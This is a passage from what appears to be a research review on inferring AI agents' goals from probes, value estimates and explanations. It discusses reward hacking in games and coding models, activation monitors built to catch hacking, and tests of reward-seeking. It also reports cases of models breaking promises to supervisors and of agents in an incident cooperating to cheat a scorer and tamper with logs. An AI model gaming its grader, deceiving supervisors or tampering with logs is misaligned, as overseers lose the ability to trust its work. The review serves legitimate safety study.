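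These readouts are predictive, but replacing activations in a single layer at the positions the probes had used did not change the model's behaviour. The behaviour changed only when the researchers replaced activations in all layers at once, either where the model reads the maze or just before it gives its answer.

### Mistaken belief or different goal?

An agent can make the same wrong move because of a mistaken belief or a different goal, as in the corridor, and decoding its map helps to tell which. If the move is the best one according to that map, the map is wrong, but if the map is accurate, the agent may have a different goal.

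Arghal and colleagues compared the model's moves with the best moves on each decoded map. On average, 82.5 per cent of the model's moves were best on the decoded map. Of the moves that were wrong in the real maze, 57.9 per cent were best on the map. They conclude that many failures come from an inaccurate picture of the maze, not from failing to pursue the goal.

This figure probably overstates the role of mistaken beliefs. Up to two of the four moves can be best in an open maze, so some wrong moves will fit a map with the goal in the wrong place by chance. Averaged over the same maze sizes, 86.9 per cent of the model's moves fitted the real maze, a higher share than fitted the decoded one. If the model acted on exactly the decoded map, its moves should fit that map better. Arghal and colleagues attribute the difference to reducing each blurred position to a single cell. When they allowed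 several candidate cells, the maps accounted for more of the moves, though a larger set of candidates would do that anyway.

One of their experiments looks more like evidence of a competing goal. In some mazes the model needed a key to open a door, and it succeeded every time. When they removed the door and left the now useless key, the model still picked it up in 17 per cent of runs, and 75 per cent of its non-optimal moves went towards it. This resembles the agent of Langosco and colleagues that collected keys it did not need, but 97.2 per cent of the model's moves were optimal, so the 75 per cent is a share of very few moves. The effect was clearer when two equally short paths led to the goal and one had a useless key on it, because the model collected the key in 67.3 per cent of those runs. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games.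 They did not check this against the model's maps, and their map decoder had no label for a key.

Even when its moves are judged against its map, an agent may have the right map and the right goal but fail to act on them. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried to separate errors in the map, the goal and the action within the same model. They decoded the model's beliefs about its position, the key and the door, and used its moves to infer how much it valued each situation. The gap is the average value of the best action under these beliefs minus the average value of the action taken. If the best action is going up, worth 2, and the model goes left, worth 1.5, the gap is 0.5. A model that really wanted the key should place a high value on getting it and have a small gap.

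Over 3,194 decisions, reasoning cut the average gap from 0.467 to 0.268. The model's actions became more consistent with its beliefs, even though the decoded beliefs became vaguer. The inferred values are a weak point because they predicted only 29.2 per cent of new actions before reasoning and 45.2 per cent after it, when guessing would get 25 per cent. Part of the fall in the gap may come from a value model that fits better.

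Okcu and colleagues also interrupted the model's reasoning and made it answer at once. Its preferred move typically stopped changing about halfway through the reasoning. When the text also stated a decision, the preference had almost always settled before that statement, by a median of 523 tokens. Swapping in reasoning from a different decision changed this model's move to match. The activation edits they tried had little effect, even though beliefs were easy to decode from those activations.

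*Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) compares, without any editing, the payoff a model earns in a game with the payoff it could have earned by choosing the best response to its own decoded belief. The model earns less, and this is also true when the belief is one it stated in words. This gap doesn't depend on whether the probe found the representation the model uses.

### Readable but unused

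Luo, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Represented but Not Used*, found a similar gap for the values of actions. They tested three language models, including GPT-OSS-20B, in a small, partly visible maze and trained linear probes to rank the four moves by distance to the goal. In 34 to 58 per cent of situations, the probe ranked the moves correctly but the model chose a worse one. The opposite happened in less than 2 per cent.

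The probe was trained on correct distances, so it shows that the information was available but not that the model rated moves by distance. A model that represented the route to the goal but was heading for a useless key would produce the same result. Like the value neurons in mathematics problems, the readout concerns success at the task the researchers set.

Pushing the activations along the probe's direction had small and inconsistent effects on the models' choices. Luo and colleagues had more success with a direction learned from pairs of mazes that differed only in whether one cell was blocked. They recorded how a model's activations changed as the values of the moves changed between the two mazes. Edits based on these changes shifted the model's choices more consistently, particularly in later layers. When they used the probe to pick a move and these edits to make the model more likely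 to choose it, the weakest model's success rate rose from 14 to 30 per cent and the strongest's from 59 to 68. The information the probe read could therefore influence the models' choices, although the probe's own direction was poorly suited to changing them.

The same contrast appears when language models write verse. If the first line of a couplet ends in "fright", the second may end in "night", and a model could choose that rhyme before it begins the line. Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, could decode the coming rhyme from activations at the line break in the largest models of three families. They then replaced those activations with ones from a couplet with a different rhyme. In Gemma-3-27B, up to 63 per cent of the second lines switched to the new rhyme. The edit did almost nothing in the other models, because they still took the rhyme from the last word of the first line.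 *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) reports a positive result for a simpler choice, between "a" and "an" before a noun the model has not yet written. Removing the features that seemed to be involved in planning ahead made Qwen-3 models worse at producing "an".

### Other drivers

Planning a route through traffic depends on predicting what other vehicles will do. In *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving*, Jeon, Kim and colleagues (2026) probed three driving models: one that imitates human drivers, one trained with PPO, and SMART, which predicts the paths of many vehicles at once. Their probes read where a nearby vehicle would be one to four seconds later, and where the model's own car would be.

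In simulated collisions, the imitation model's predictions for the area close to the car began to stand out only in the last second, too late to brake or swerve. The PPO model showed a similar pattern in far fewer collisions. This delay suggests a failure of forecasting more than a wrong goal.

Jeon and colleagues then edited the predictions, either moving another vehicle into the car's intended path or replacing a wrong prediction with the correct one. They checked whether the decoded plan for the car changed as it should.

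| Driving model | Plan avoided the moved vehicle | Plan recovered after a correction |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 28 of 43 | 8 of 16 |
| PPO | 32 of 53 | 5 of 5 |
| SMART | 33 of 51 | 7 of 13 |

As with the robot carrying the glasses, correcting the forecast should repair a bad plan only if the forecast caused it. Plans recovered in 20 of the 34 cases, which suggests that wrong forecasts often caused the bad plans. The other 14 cases don't show that the goal was bad, since an edit can fail for many reasons. The samples are small, and the outcome measured was a decoded plan, not the path the car drove. As the Sokoban probes showed, a decoded plan can change without the action changing.

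### What a plan shows about the objective

When a decoded plan is complete and the agent acts on it, the plan shows where the agent is trying to get to. In Sokoban the routes end at the targets. The agents that Bush and colleagues' edits sent the long way round still solved the level, which supports this reading. Taufeeque and colleagues found that when they stopped forcing a poor plan on the agent, it usually made a better one and followed that. If an agent keeps pursuing an objective after its route changes, that objective is more likely to be its goal than a step towards it. A decoded plan can show this goal before the agent moves, which neither a record of its choices nor a single value estimate can do.

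The last step in a decoded plan may not be the agent's final goal. If a ten-move plan ends at a key, the agent could want the key itself or need it to open a door later. The plan also doesn't show which feature of its destination matters to the agent. As with value estimates, finding that out requires testing the agent in a new situation, such as a CoinRun level with the coin moved.

A plan also doesn't show why the agent prefers one route to another. The trained Sokoban network usually takes the shorter of two routes because its plan grows one square at a time, so the shorter route is usually finished first. An observer would naturally conclude that the network weighs the reward penalty of 0.1 per step, but Taufeeque and colleagues found no sign of route length in the strength of the plan's activations. To test whether the route finished first wins, they started the network with two partly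 built routes for the same box, one 13 squares long and the other 7, each missing its last two squares. The network chose the longer route, which added a penalty of at least 0.6. When they left the longer route three squares short and the shorter route two, it chose the shorter.

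## Reward hacking and the limits of predicted reward

When a predicted reward doesn't arrive, the prediction error can reveal that an agent's goal has misgeneralized, as it did in the changed corridor. Reward hacking produces no such error, because the agent receives the flawed reward that its critic predicted. The critic's estimate is high and correct, just as it would be for an agent that did what its designers wanted.

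### A boat that never finishes

The standard example comes from CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. Players try to finish the race quickly, but the game awards points only for hitting targets along the route. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), by Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, describes a reinforcement learning agent that found a lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and knock over the same three targets each time they reappeared. Its boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way along the track, but the agent still scored 20 per cent more than human players on average.

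Google DeepMind (2020) treats the targets as a shaping reward that changed the best policy because it was not potential-based. Without discounting, potential-based rewards would sum to zero over each lap, but the targets give reward every time the agent hits them.

OpenAI's post gives no value estimates, so the following numbers are invented. Suppose that each circle pays 3 points and that the discount factor is 0.9 per circle. Racing pays more, 4 points in the same amount of time, but the race ends after six such periods. Then

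V(circling) = 3 + 0.9 × 3 + 0.81 × 3 + … = 3 / (1 − 0.9) = 30

V(racing) = 4 × (1 − 0.9⁶) / (1 − 0.9) = 18.7

A critic that predicts a value of 30 in the lagoon is right. The formula for recovering the reward also gives the right answer, 30 − 0.9 × 30 = 3 points per circle. Someone comparing the two agents by their predicted values would think the circling agent was the better racer.

| What the investigator sees | Circling agent | Racing agent |
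|---|---|---|
| Total value | 30 | 18.7 |
| Value from targets | 30 | 18.7 |
| Value by period | 3, 2.7, 2.4 and so on without end | 4, 3.6, 3.2, 2.9, 2.6, 2.4, then nothing |
| Video | A burning boat goes round in circles | The boat crosses the finishing line |

*Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, by MacGlashan, Archer and colleagues, splits the value by source to help designers debug actor-critic agents. That split would not expose the problem here, because every point in the game comes from a target, however well the agent races. The designers would have to add a forecast of something that earns no reward, such as the probability of finishing, which would be 0 for the circling agent. The split by time contains a clue, because a race should end, but the clue takes some thought to spot.

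Anyone who knows that the game is a race can see the fault within seconds of watching the video, so in this case an explanation of choice is more useful than a value estimate. That would not be true for the claw that Ngo and colleagues describe, because the supervisors were already watching through the camera when they rewarded the fake grasp. A forecast of whether the claw will touch the ball would help them more than another look at the same footage.

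An investigator can detect reward hacking in these examples only by comparing the expected reward with a separate account of what the designers want. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming* includes this comparison in its definition. Two reward functions are hackable if some change of policy increases the return under one and decreases it under the other. Game score and finishing are a hackable pair because switching from racing to circling raises the score from 18.7 to 30 and lowers the probability of finishing from 1 to 0. The paper proves that if every policy is allowed, including random ones, two reward functions that rank policies differently are hackable unless one of them is constant.

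The separate account can be much rougher than a reward function. "The boat should finish" is enough to catch an agent that stays in the lagoon, even though it would be a poor reward for training a fast racer, since a beginner might never reach the line and so never learn. Clark and Amodei thought that a very small amount of human feedback might have prevented the circling.

### Monitors trained on examples of hacking

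Language models can also hack their rewards, for example by altering the tests that grade their code. Many of these models have no critic, so researchers have looked for signs of hacking in the models' activations.

In *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations*, Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao (2026) fine-tuned three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They trained one version of each on ordinary instructions, as a control, and another on answers that exploit the way they will be graded. They recorded the activations in the last four layers while the models wrote. They used a sparse autoencoder to describe each activation as a combination of a few features out of thousands, then trained a linear classifier on those features to tell the two versions apart. The monitor averages the classifier's probabilities over all the words and layers and reports hacking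 if the average is at least 0.5.

Wilhelm and colleagues also tested the monitor on versions trained on mixtures of the two datasets, which it had not seen. They compared its verdicts with those of GPT-4o, which read the finished answers. The scores are F1 scores, which combine precision (the share of alarms that were correct) and recall (the share of hacks caught).

| Hacking examples in the training data | Falcon | Llama | Qwen |
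|---|---|---|---|
| None (control) | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 5% | 0.907 | 0.760 | 0.897 |
| 10% | 0.868 | 0.837 | 0.862 |
| 50% | 0.903 | 0.946 | 0.868 |
| 90% | 0.868 | 0.941 | 0.862 |
| All | 0.903 | 0.961 | 0.784 |

The perfect scores in the first row imply that the monitor raised no false alarms on the control models. For the other models, F1 does not show how the errors divide between false alarms and missed hacks. F1 can also make a monitor look better than it is when hacking is common. If 80 per cent of a model's answers were hacks, a monitor that flagged every answer would have a precision of 0.8 and a recall of 1, so its F1 would be 2 × 0.8 × 1 / 1.8 = 0.89.

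A more basic problem is that the classifier learned to identify which version of the model it was given. It treated every word from the hack-trained version as an example of hacking, even in honest passages, so any difference between the two datasets, such as topic or style, could help it. The average score rose with the share of hacking examples in the training data, but a detector of the fine-tuning itself would show the same rise.

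In Llama the signal was strongest early in the written reasoning and then faded, while in Qwen it built up towards the end. Asking for written reasoning raised the scores of some models trained on 5 or 10 per cent hacking examples, but not the scores of the control models. Wilhelm and colleagues point out that this evidence is only correlational.

Later work labelled the hacking itself. Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *Proactive Monitoring and Mitigation of Reward Hacking in Recursively Improving AI*, wanted a monitor ready before a model began to hack. They started with GPT-OSS-20B, which hardly ever hacked in their coding environment, and a version trained with 360 steps of reinforcement learning, which often did. The model writes Python programs to pass hidden tests, and it can cheat by bypassing the equality checks, ending the test process with a success code or altering the test report.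 Its instructions describe these weaknesses and forbid it to exploit them.

Ustaomeroglu and Qu built the monitor without using the later version of the model. Another language model wrote three kinds of examples: carrying out an exploit, considering one but solving the problem honestly, and never considering one. They ran these texts through the original model and trained an encoder to compress its activations into a short list of numbers from which a second network could predict the next list. Using labels on the passages where an exploit was adopted or carried out, they trained the first number in the list to serve as a hacking score.

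On 553 answers from the later version, the monitor flagged every hacked answer and raised 14 false alarms. In ten of those 14, a language model judge had also marked reasoning related to an exploit. In one of the ten, the monitored model committed to an exploit but stopped before writing any code, so a check of the final answer found nothing. The probability that a hacking token scored higher than an honest one was 0.995. That figure excludes passages that only considered hacking, which are presumably the hardest to classify.

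Ustaomeroglu and Qu also compressed the model's activations with an encoder trained without any hacking labels, grouped the compressed states into clusters, and found which clusters went with hacking. On average, the model's states moved towards those clusters before the first token the judge had marked as hacking. Pushing the activations in the direction that lowered the monitor's score reduced detected hacking from 37.5 per cent of answers to none. The model kept all its earlier honest solutions that passed the tests, but more answers ended without a solution.

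### Does the monitor read expected reward?

The success of these monitors is a reason to doubt that they read expected reward. A model that solves an easy problem honestly and a model that cheats on a hard one can both expect full reward. A perfect readout of expected reward would be high in both cases, so it would be a poor detector of hacking. Ustaomeroglu and Qu's monitor scores the two cases differently because its labels distinguished them. People had decided in advance that returning an object that compares equal to everything is cheating, so the labels contained separate information about what the designers want.

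The monitor detects something closer to a plan than to a value estimate. The steering result suggests that the model uses something along that direction, and the early shift suggests that it begins moving towards an exploit before committing to one in writing. But the monitor only has to recognise ways of cheating that its makers anticipated. It does not have to represent why the model cheats, which might be to get the reward, to finish the task, or out of habit.

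Anthropic has reported findings that come closer to the question of motive. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) reports that probes on Claude Fable 5 showed that the model represents environments differently depending on how easy they are to hack. This distinction grew during training. Steering against the model's representation of the grader, the process that scores its output, changed its behaviour and lowered its training reward. In Claude Opus 4.8, a monitor found signs of grader awareness in about 5 per cent of sampled training episodes, even where neither the prompt nor the model's writing mentioned grading. However, a model can know what a grader rewards without working to please it.

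### Changing the expectation and watching the choice

Højmark and colleagues, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, devised a test for the difference. They define reward-seeking as the degree to which a model represents its grader and acts on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. A model can hack a reward without doing this, for example if it has learned to skip difficult tests. A reward-seeker can also behave well as long as the grader rewards good behaviour.

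The test uses choices in programming style that have no right answer. To build a list in Python, for example, a programmer can write a compact one-line "comprehension" or a longer loop. The researchers make two copies of a model. They teach the first that its grader rewards comprehensions and that its developer prefers loops, and they teach the second the reverse. Both copies then write code for the same tasks, and the researchers count how often each uses comprehensions:

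gap = rate when the grader rewards comprehensions − rate when the developer prefers them

Each rate comes from a copy in which the other party has the opposite preference. An idealised model would give one of these results:

| What guides the model | Grader rewards comprehensions, developer prefers loops | Grader rewards loops, developer prefers comprehensions | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| The grader | Comprehensions | Loops | +1 |
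| The developer | Loops | Comprehensions | −1 |
| A habit of writing loops | Loops | Loops | 0 |

Reading the models' beliefs would not separate these cases, because all three models could know equally well what the grader rewards. A record of choices from the first copy alone would not separate them either, because the second and third models both write loops there. Bellot and colleagues had to assume the goal to infer beliefs from choices, whereas Højmark and colleagues set the beliefs themselves, so they can take the change in choices as evidence about the goal. For this one expectation, a positive gap also supports premise 3, that the expectation produces the choice, and nobody has to find the expectation inside the network first.

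To change the beliefs, they fine-tune the model on invented documents such as news articles, company memos and academic papers. For each party, they write a description of a world in which it has the chosen preference. A language model extracts facts from the description and expands them into about 4,600 documents, or roughly 10 million tokens. The two parties in a conflict get equal amounts of text. The documents describe each party's preferences but not how AI models behave, because the fine-tuned model might simply imitate that behaviour.

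Stating the preferences in the prompt would take far less work, but models can recognise that as a test. One model in these experiments said it should side with users because graders would reward that. Prompts do sometimes work, however. In an example from the accompanying post, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), the user asks for an odd number, a stray block of data shows that the grader rewards even ones, and the model returns 4.

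The conflict includes a second party to prevent another error. In early experiments, the researchers taught models about one party at a time. One model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that EU law required comprehensions, concluded that the leadership must approve of EU law, and wrote comprehensions. A model that cared only about its users could likewise infer that they want whatever the grader rewards. Open conflict between the two parties blocks that inference.

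### Results across training

Højmark and colleagues first tried the method on models whose goals they had chosen. They trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, one to please the user, one the grader and one OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, every version followed the party it had learned to please. When the grader and the user conflicted, for example, the grader-pleasing version favoured the grader by 81 percentage points. On three other sets of tasks, the user-pleasing version leaned slightly towards the grader. The original model had already leaned that way, and the training to please the user was the least successful of the three.

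They also tested two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained to hack coding tests. These models had learned to edit the test files. Averaged over the grader's conflicts with three other parties, the gap on comprehensions was 33 points for the original gpt-oss-120b and 86 for the version that hacked. For Kimi K2.5 the gap rose only from 2 to 15, which matched Redwood's impression that this model had learned to hack less thoroughly. The invented documents never mentioned test files, so the hacking models' greater sensitivity to the grader seems to extend beyond the particular trick they had learned.

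The main experiment followed OpenAI's reasoning model o3 through four stages of a capabilities-focused training run that included no safety training. At each stage the researchers trained 36 copies, one for each combination of three style features, six pairs of parties and two directions. The average gap in favour of the grader grew during the run, while the gaps between the other parties changed much less. The trend was clear on short Python tasks and on a task involving a promise, but mixed on two other sets.

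They then tested honesty instead of programming style. In the promise task, the model must promise a supervisor not to use an editing tool that it needs to finish its work. The documents described either a grader that rewards finishing the task and leadership that demands honesty, or the reverse.

| Stage of training | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded completion | Broke it when the grader rewarded honesty | Difference |
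|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Højmark and colleagues report the gap for the style features in log-odds, because a rate already near 0 or 100 per cent has little room to move. By the same measure, the early model's odds of breaking the promise were about twice as high when the grader rewarded completion, and the late model's were about 68 times as high.

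The late model broke its promise about 87 per cent of the time before it read any of the documents. Most of the difference therefore comes from the copy that learned to expect a reward for honesty, which became much more honest. Someone who tested only that copy would have had good reason to trust it. A second task, in which the model is under pressure to falsify reports to a regulator, also showed a small difference early in training and a large one late.

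The written reasoning sometimes revealed the motive. In one transcript, the late model recalled that the leadership treats a broken commitment as a serious failure, decided that its grader would probably run unit tests, and broke the promise. But reading the reasoning would not catch every case. On tasks designed to reveal reward-seeking, two o3 checkpoints reasoned about graders in 30 to 32 per cent of transcripts but took final actions aimed at the grader in 39 to 42 per cent.

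The method has several weaknesses:

- It measures a tendency over many tasks. It cannot flag a single answer, and the style experiments on o3 alone took 144 fine-tuned copies.
- Fine-tuning on the documents could change more than the intended beliefs, and Højmark and colleagues did not compare the copies broadly with the originals on unrelated tasks.
- Small differences between the documents about two parties could favour one of them. This could bias a single gap, but it does not explain why the gap grew during training.
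- The tasks were mostly short, and the evidence of growth comes from one training run.
- A model that works out what the documents are for might hide its preferences.

A gap of zero is also hard to interpret, because the model may not have recalled the documents while it worked. This matters for the one attempt to repeat the result on an open model. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) applied the method to Olmo 3, which has published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and found no effect. One explanation is that Olmo's training did not make it a reward-seeker. But Højmark and colleagues needed many revisions of their documents and training recipe to get reliable results, and they warn that a null result on a new model could just mean that the set-up needs more work.

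Even a large gap leaves some doubt about the model's goal. A model might please its grader for its own sake or to avoid being modified, and both would count as reward-seeking on the test. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that several motives close to reward-seeking are at least as plausible, and that they carry different risks. Telling them apart would require new tests in which the motives conflict, such as a choice between a high reward now and avoiding modification later.

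### When training favours reward-seeking

A trait can spread during training even if nobody rewards it. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) models this with the Price equation, which biologists use to describe natural selection. In its simplest form, the equation is

change in the trait's average = covariance of trait and reward / average reward

Suppose that 20 per cent of a model's answers involve reasoning about the grader and receive an average reward of 0.9, while the rest average 0.4. The overall average is 0.5, and the covariance between this reasoning and reward is 0.2 × 0.9 − 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.08. If each answer becomes more or less common in proportion to its reward, the share that reasons about the grader rises by 0.08 / 0.5 = 0.16, to 36 per cent. The equation gives the same result whether the reasoning caused the higher reward or only occurred alongside something else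 that did. In a toy model trained with GRPO, the paper's version of the equation closely tracked the rise and fall of a trait that had no effect on reward. A trait could not spread if none of the answers displayed it.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, introduces a broader framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. One such pressure may come from the variety of training environments. An earlier toy model, *Physics of RL*, suggests that more diverse training makes reward-seeking more likely. For example, suppose that a trick specific to one environment improves the reward there by 0.5, and that working out what the grader rewards improves it by 0.3 in any environment. In a single environment, training favours the trick. If the same amount of training covers ten environments,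 each with its own trick, then each trick improves the average reward by only 0.05, while working out what the grader rewards still improves it by 0.3.

In the toy model, reward-seeking reasoning that was rare at the start still took over when training was diverse enough. The rarer it was, the more diverse training had to be. The growth in o3's gap is consistent with this account but does not test it, because Højmark and colleagues compared stages of one run and did not vary the range of environments.

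This prediction complicates the usual remedy for goal misgeneralization, which is to train on more varied environments. In CoinRun, adding levels with the coin in other places helped because an agent that ran to the right lost reward on those levels. A reward-seeker that correctly works out what each new environment rewards loses no reward, so the added variety doesn't train away its reward-seeking.

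### Agents that investigated their scorer

Investigators have also had to infer agents' motives after the fact. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) spent six days at OpenAI examining what happened, and reported on it in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research.

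About 1,200 agents, each supposedly isolated, had been using an unsanctioned message board. According to a summary by Greenblatt (2026), they developed a universal cheat for the test within four hours. They then worked together for days to find out how to make the scorer accept their cheats, and tried to tamper with logs. The investigators concluded that the main motive for the attack was to learn how the scorer worked.

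They drew this conclusion from the agents' reasoning, messages and actions, without a value estimate or a probe. The actions provide much of the evidence. An agent that only wanted to solve the exercises would have had little use for a scorer that accepts false solutions, so this behaviour separates two motives that an ordinary high score would not distinguish. It does not show what the agents would have done if they had believed that the scorer rewarded staying inside the sandbox. Højmark and colleagues make that comparison by changing a model's beliefs.

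The written record was not entirely reliable either. According to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, the investigators found that 7 per cent of the transcripts they examined were spoofed. An explanation based on what agents wrote could therefore rest on fake transcripts.

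## Can people identify an agent's goal from an explanation?

Premise 4 is that a human reader can recover an agent's objective from a readout of what it expects. Only experiments with readers can test this, and most research on explaining reinforcement learning agents includes none. *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* (Towers, Du and colleagues, 2025) cites a survey of 74 papers in this field, of which only 16 had a user study.

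### Predicting an action and naming a goal

Researchers who test explanations on people have mostly asked them to predict the agent's next action. *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Gyevnar and Towers, 2025) compares this task with picking the agent's goal from a list. Predicting an action is easy to score, but participants can often guess it, and one action gives little information about an episode that lasts for hundreds of actions. To test people on the goal, researchers have to write several reward functions and train an agent on each.

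Someone can predict an agent's moves well but fail to name its goal, or the reverse. On ordinary CoinRun levels, for example, a person could predict every move without noticing that the agent ignores the coin. A person can also know that a chess program is trying to win without being able to predict its next move. People looking for misaligned objectives need to identify the agent's goal, so naming the goal is the more relevant test.

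Choosing the agent's goal from a list is still easier than a real investigation, because the list contains the right answer. The researchers also take the training reward to be the agent's goal. If the goal had misgeneralized, they would mark a participant wrong for correctly naming the proxy.

### Four goals in Ms. Pacman

Towers and colleagues used Ms. Pacman, a game in which the player eats dots in a maze while avoiding ghosts. Eating an energy pill turns the ghosts blue for a while, and the player can then eat them too. They trained one Q-learning agent for each of four goals:

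| Goal | Reward |
|---|---|
| Eat dots | 1 for each dot |
| Eat energy pills and ghosts | 1 for each pill or blue ghost |
| Survive | 0.5 for each step alive |
| Lose a life | −0.5 for each step alive |

One hundred people recruited online answered four questions about each of four kinds of explanation. Each question showed a position in the game with an explanation of one agent's decision. Participants chose which of the four goals the agent had, so guessing would be right 25 per cent of the time.

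| Explanation | What it shows | Medium | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar past behaviour | What the agent did from a similar position in training | Video | 53.0% |
| Reward forecast | The reward the agent expects at each of the next 40 steps | Text and chart | 34.9% |
| Next action | The action the agent will take | Text | 28.7% |
| Saliency map | The parts of the screen that most influence the next action | Image | 22.5% |

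About 5 people in 100 would get at least three of the four questions right by guessing. With the videos, 44 in 100 did, compared with 9 for the reward forecasts, 8 for the next-action descriptions, and 5 for the saliency maps.

People did best with the two explanations that cover more than the next action, the video and the reward forecast. The video beat the forecast by 18 percentage points, yet it shows behaviour and contains no value estimate, so the results don't show that expectations reveal goals better than choices do. People may have done better because they saw a longer stretch of time, whether as actions or as expected rewards. The medium could also explain the ranking, since a video is easier to follow than a chart of numbers.

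Most of the reward forecast's success came from one goal, which was to lose a life. Participants identified the agent with that goal 50.5 per cent of the time, but averaged only about 30 per cent on the other three goals. Losing a life was the only goal with negative rewards, so the minus signs were enough to identify it.

The forecasts should have been enough to distinguish the other goals too. Before discounting, an agent rewarded for surviving should expect 0.5 at every step. An agent rewarded for dots should expect a reward only when it reaches a dot, and one rewarded for pills and ghosts should expect longer gaps between rewards. But participants had to know the reward scheme for each goal and connect it with the chart. Value estimates can therefore contain information about the objective, as premise 1 requires, even if readers cannot use it.

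Losing a life is also the goal that looks most like a misaligned objective, since no sensible player would pursue it. People identified this goal 45 per cent of the time from the video, and about as often from the reward forecast. However, an agent with an unwanted goal may expect only positive rewards, as the boat that circled in the lagoon did.

Participants who read the next-action description were right 46.5 per cent of the time about the agent trained to survive, but slightly worse than chance on average about the others. They chose "survive" in 144 of their 400 answers, so choosing it equally often without reading the explanation would have made them right about the surviving agent 36 per cent of the time. Towers and colleagues suspect that people preferred to believe that an agent was trying to survive or eat dots rather than die. A reader with this bias is likely to overlook a misaligned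 agent.

With saliency maps, the most popular answer was wrong for all four agents. For example, people most often chose "eat dots" for the agent trying to lose a life. Towers and colleagues suggest that people can read a goal from a saliency map only if they and the network agree on which features matter for that goal. An earlier study, *Transparency and Explanation in Deep Reinforcement Learning Neural Networks* (2018), found that maps highlighting objects were no better than plain screenshots for predicting what a Pacman agent would do.

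Q-learning agents choose actions using their value estimates, so premise 3, that the agent's choice comes from the estimate someone reads out, holds here. The low score for reward forecasts suggests that people had trouble reading them, unless the forecasts themselves were poor.

### Confidence and understanding

Participants were often confident in wrong answers. They said they were confident or very confident in 220 of their 400 answers about next-action descriptions, but only 28 per cent of those 220 were right. For saliency maps, they were this confident in 188 answers, of which 24 per cent were right. Confidence was a useful guide to whether an answer was right only for the videos, where accuracy rose from 49 per cent for answers given with neutral confidence to 60 per cent for very confident ones.

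Participants also rated, from 1 to 5, how well each kind of explanation helped them understand the agent's goal. The videos averaged 3.56 and the next-action descriptions 3.50, although people were right nearly twice as often with the videos. The reward forecasts came second for accuracy but received the lowest average rating, 3.01. Towers and colleagues found no correlation between people's accuracy and how well they felt they understood an explanation.

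Some of the results may reflect the survey more than the explanations. Several participants said the task or the explanations confused them, and this could have hurt the reward forecasts most, since they were the most technical. The survey had no attention checks after the opening questions. The agents also sometimes pursued their goals badly, which would make those goals harder to recognise in any explanation.

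### Earlier tests of preference and prediction

Some earlier studies asked only which explanation people liked. Van der Waa, van Diggelen and colleagues (2018), in *Contrastive explanations for reinforcement learning in terms of expected consequences*, developed a method for answering questions such as "Why do you go up and then right, instead of right and then up?". Developers first define concepts that a user would recognise, such as being next to a monster, and mark outcomes as good or bad. The method then adds a bonus to the agent's Q-values for the actions the user proposed:

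Q_alternative(s, a) = Q(s, a) + bonus(s, a)

In cell 3 of the corridor, for example, the bonus for going left would have to exceed 9 − 7.29 = 1.71. The bonus shrinks with distance from the current state, so the simulated agent gradually returns to its usual policy. A transition model predicts where each policy leads, and the explanation lists the outcomes that occur under one but not the other. If both routes go through a forest but only the user's route passes the monster, the explanation includes only the monster.

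Van der Waa and colleagues showed 82 people pairs of example explanations and asked which one helped them more. People preferred explanations of a whole policy to explanations of a single action, and liked explanations with plenty of information. Both kinds described expected consequences, so the study did not compare explaining what an agent expects with explaining what it chooses. It also did not test whether the preferred explanations gave people correct beliefs about the agent.

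*(When) Are Contrastive Explanations of Reinforcement Learning Helpful?* (Narayanan, Lage and Doshi-Velez, 2022) tested how well people could predict a policy's actions. Participants learned a simple rule for moving through a maze and then saw decision trees describing another policy. A complete tree gave every action, while a contrastive tree gave only those that differed from the familiar rule. The 51 people who passed the practice questions predicted the policy's next action with similar accuracy either way, but they were faster with the complete tree when both trees were large or when the complete one was smaller. The contrastive tree was never significantly better, even when it was much smaller. The experiment compared two ways to explain what a policy chooses, but the policies came from randomly generated rules, so there was no goal to identify.

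*Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2019) measured how well 124 participants predicted and understood an agent's decisions. They watched the agent play a simple strategy game in which it had to attack one of several objects each turn. Some saw saliency maps, some saw bars showing the agent's value estimate split by type of reward, some saw both and some saw neither. Participants predicted each of 14 attacks before seeing the explanation for it, and at the end they described how the agent made decisions.

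People who saw both explanations described the agent significantly better than those who saw neither. Reward bars significantly improved the descriptions, while the evidence that saliency maps helped was weaker. But on three of the attacks, people with both explanations made the worst predictions and people with neither made the best. Several participants complained that there was too much to take in.

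The reward bars also showed an error that was not visible in the agent's choices. The agent never attacked its own side if it could avoid it, but even when it attacked an enemy, it expected heavy losses from hitting its own side. During training it had made random exploratory attacks, some of which hit friendly units, and its value estimates still allowed for such attacks after the exploration had stopped. Eight participants noticed this unjustified expectation, all of whom had seen the reward bars. This is good evidence that explaining what an agent expects can show people something that its behaviour does not. However, the error was in the agent's forecast rather than its goal, and because about half of the participants saw the bars, most of those who could have noticed it did not.

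### Asking what an agent cares about

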